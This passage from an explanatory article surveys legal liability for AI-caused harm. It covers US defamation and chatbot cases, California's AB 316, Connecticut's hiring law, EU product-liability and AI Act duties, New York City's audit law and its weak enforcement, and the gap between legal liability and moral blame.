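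In 2025, a US court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI over false statements from ChatGPT, after considering the care the company had taken. Petrin concludes from such cases that courts will not hold a developer liable merely for releasing a system it knows can make mistakes, and that warnings and efforts to reduce errors count in its favour. He also finds that courts examine how the company designed the system, what risks it created and what it delegated, rather than whether the AI itself behaved wrongfully. For example, a Florida court let a claim against the chatbot maker Character Technologies proceed because releasing the chatbot had allegedly created a foreseeable risk to users. The parties later settled.

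### Laws against blaming the machine

Two US states have passed laws to stop defendants from making the argument Air Canada appeared to make. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars these defendants from using the defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

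The defendant can still use any other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, and can try to show that someone else was partly at fault. Legislators clarified these points in late amendments, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for the state senate. The same analysis sets out the existing rule that people are liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. AB 316 leaves that rule in place, so the victim normally still has to prove that the defendant was careless.

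If a retailer's AI agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer cannot defend itself by showing that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that it tested the agent properly and nobody could have foreseen the leak, or that the agent's supplier was to blame. The foreseeability argument is close to the one the law forbids, since an agent's actions are often hard to foresee because it acts independently. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called the law a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). It may be less powerful than she suggests, because a careful company can still use its best defence, that it could not have foreseen the harm.

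Connecticut's law is narrower and more detailed. Governor Ned Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), using automated technology for an employment decision "shall not be a defense against a complaint alleging a discriminatory practice". The rule has applied since 1 October 2026, but only to complaints against employers, because the act does not add it to the neighbouring rules on employment agencies and trade unions. Mills calls Connecticut the first state to remove this defence, although California's more general ban was already nine months old.

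Connecticut employers can still defend themselves by showing that a job genuinely requires the characteristic in question. A court may also consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found, and what the employer did about the results. Schmidt's company could not excuse itself by blaming the software, but it could offer its tests and certificate as evidence, though the court would not have to accept them as sufficient. An employer that found a problem through testing and ignored it would probably be worse off than if it had never tested.

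From October 2027, employers must also tell applicants, before making a decision, that they are using such technology, what it is for, and what data it will analyse. This applies if the system's output "meaningfully alters" the outcome, which would include a ranking that hides 970 of 1,000 applicants from the recruiter. Employers can withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these notice rules, so an applicant who never receives a notice cannot sue over it.

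### The European Union in December 2026

The EU has no general law that makes a company liable for what its AI systems decide. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mostly on national law.

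The new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses. A family in the position of Wanda Holbrook's could use it, but a rejected applicant or borrower could not.

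Even under this strict liability, a manufacturer generally does not have to pay if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. A deployer is liable as a manufacturer only in limited cases, such as when it has substantially modified the product.

The AI Act puts duties on deployers of high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The EU has postponed these duties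 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The act provides for fines but does not give victims a right to compensation, although a breach could help them prove negligence under national law.

Workers for delivery and taxi apps have stronger protection under the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to implement by 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its systems, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for overruling the software. These rules address two weaknesses of human review, which are that reviewers can lack time and can be punished for disagreeing. Workers can also demand written reasons and ask for a review. The directive does not give these rights to job applicants at ordinary employers, who must rely on more general laws such as the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

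### Compliance with New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race, and by the two combined. Such an audit would have caught the disparity in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants. But the city's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so the auditor could have excluded Black women if slightly fewer had applied. The law does not require a tool to reach any particular result.

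Few employers seem to have published audits. For a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, a condition the city defines narrowly. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply, and an outsider cannot check.

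The city did not do much checking either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. Applicants who do not know that software rejected them are also unlikely to complain.

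Mills reports that an employer faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counted separately. A full year of unlawful use could therefore cost up to $546,500. But if only one offender in 100 had to pay, the expected cost would be $5,465, and an employer interested only in money would skip any audit that cost more. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so the odds of having to pay may change.

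### Who pays and who is to blame

A company is often both liable and to blame for a harm, as when its managers carelessly cause an injury, but the law can also make a party pay for reasons unrelated to fault. Custers and colleagues identify two such reasons. The party may be well placed to prevent the harm, or it may benefit from the activity that led to it. For example, an employer that carefully hires and supervises a driver still has to pay if the driver carelessly hits someone on the job.

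European discrimination law can separate legal liability from moral blame even more sharply. In 1990 the EU Court of Justice ruled in favour of Elisabeth Dekker, whom a Dutch training centre had refused a job because she was pregnant. The court held that if a country relies on civil liability to enforce the ban on sex discrimination, any breach makes the employer fully liable, even if it was not at fault. If a court treated the rejection in Schmidt's case as sex discrimination, her company might have to compensate the applicant despite its tests, but its managers would have the same moral excuse as before.

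People and companies can also be to blame without being held legally liable. A supplier's executive who knows that a model treats a group unfairly may be to blame even if the law doesn't protect that group. In New York City, an employer that hid bad audit results would deserve blame even if it were never fined.

Many cases, such as the Herzberg family's claim against Uber, end in a settlement without a finding on either question. An insurer may pay the damages, which spreads the cost over companies that had no connection with the harm. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal did find fault, but it attributed the carelessness to Air Canada as a whole and did not need to identify who had written, tested or approved the chatbot's answers. Petrin thinks AI may eventually lead to a system in which courts judge the company as a whole and managers' personal fault plays only a small part.

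For now, directors can still be sued personally. In a 2026 comment on directors who use AI to summarise their board papers, the Federal Court of Australia accepted that technology may help them understand the material but warned that it "cannot displace judgment". Courts have given little guidance on how closely directors must supervise the AI that the rest of the company uses. Petrin suggests that rulings against companies will help define that duty, since a board that knows what courts expect of the company has less excuse for failing to meet those expectations. A shareholder could then sue the directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise a hiring system, but any damages would go to the company rather than to the applicants it had rejected.
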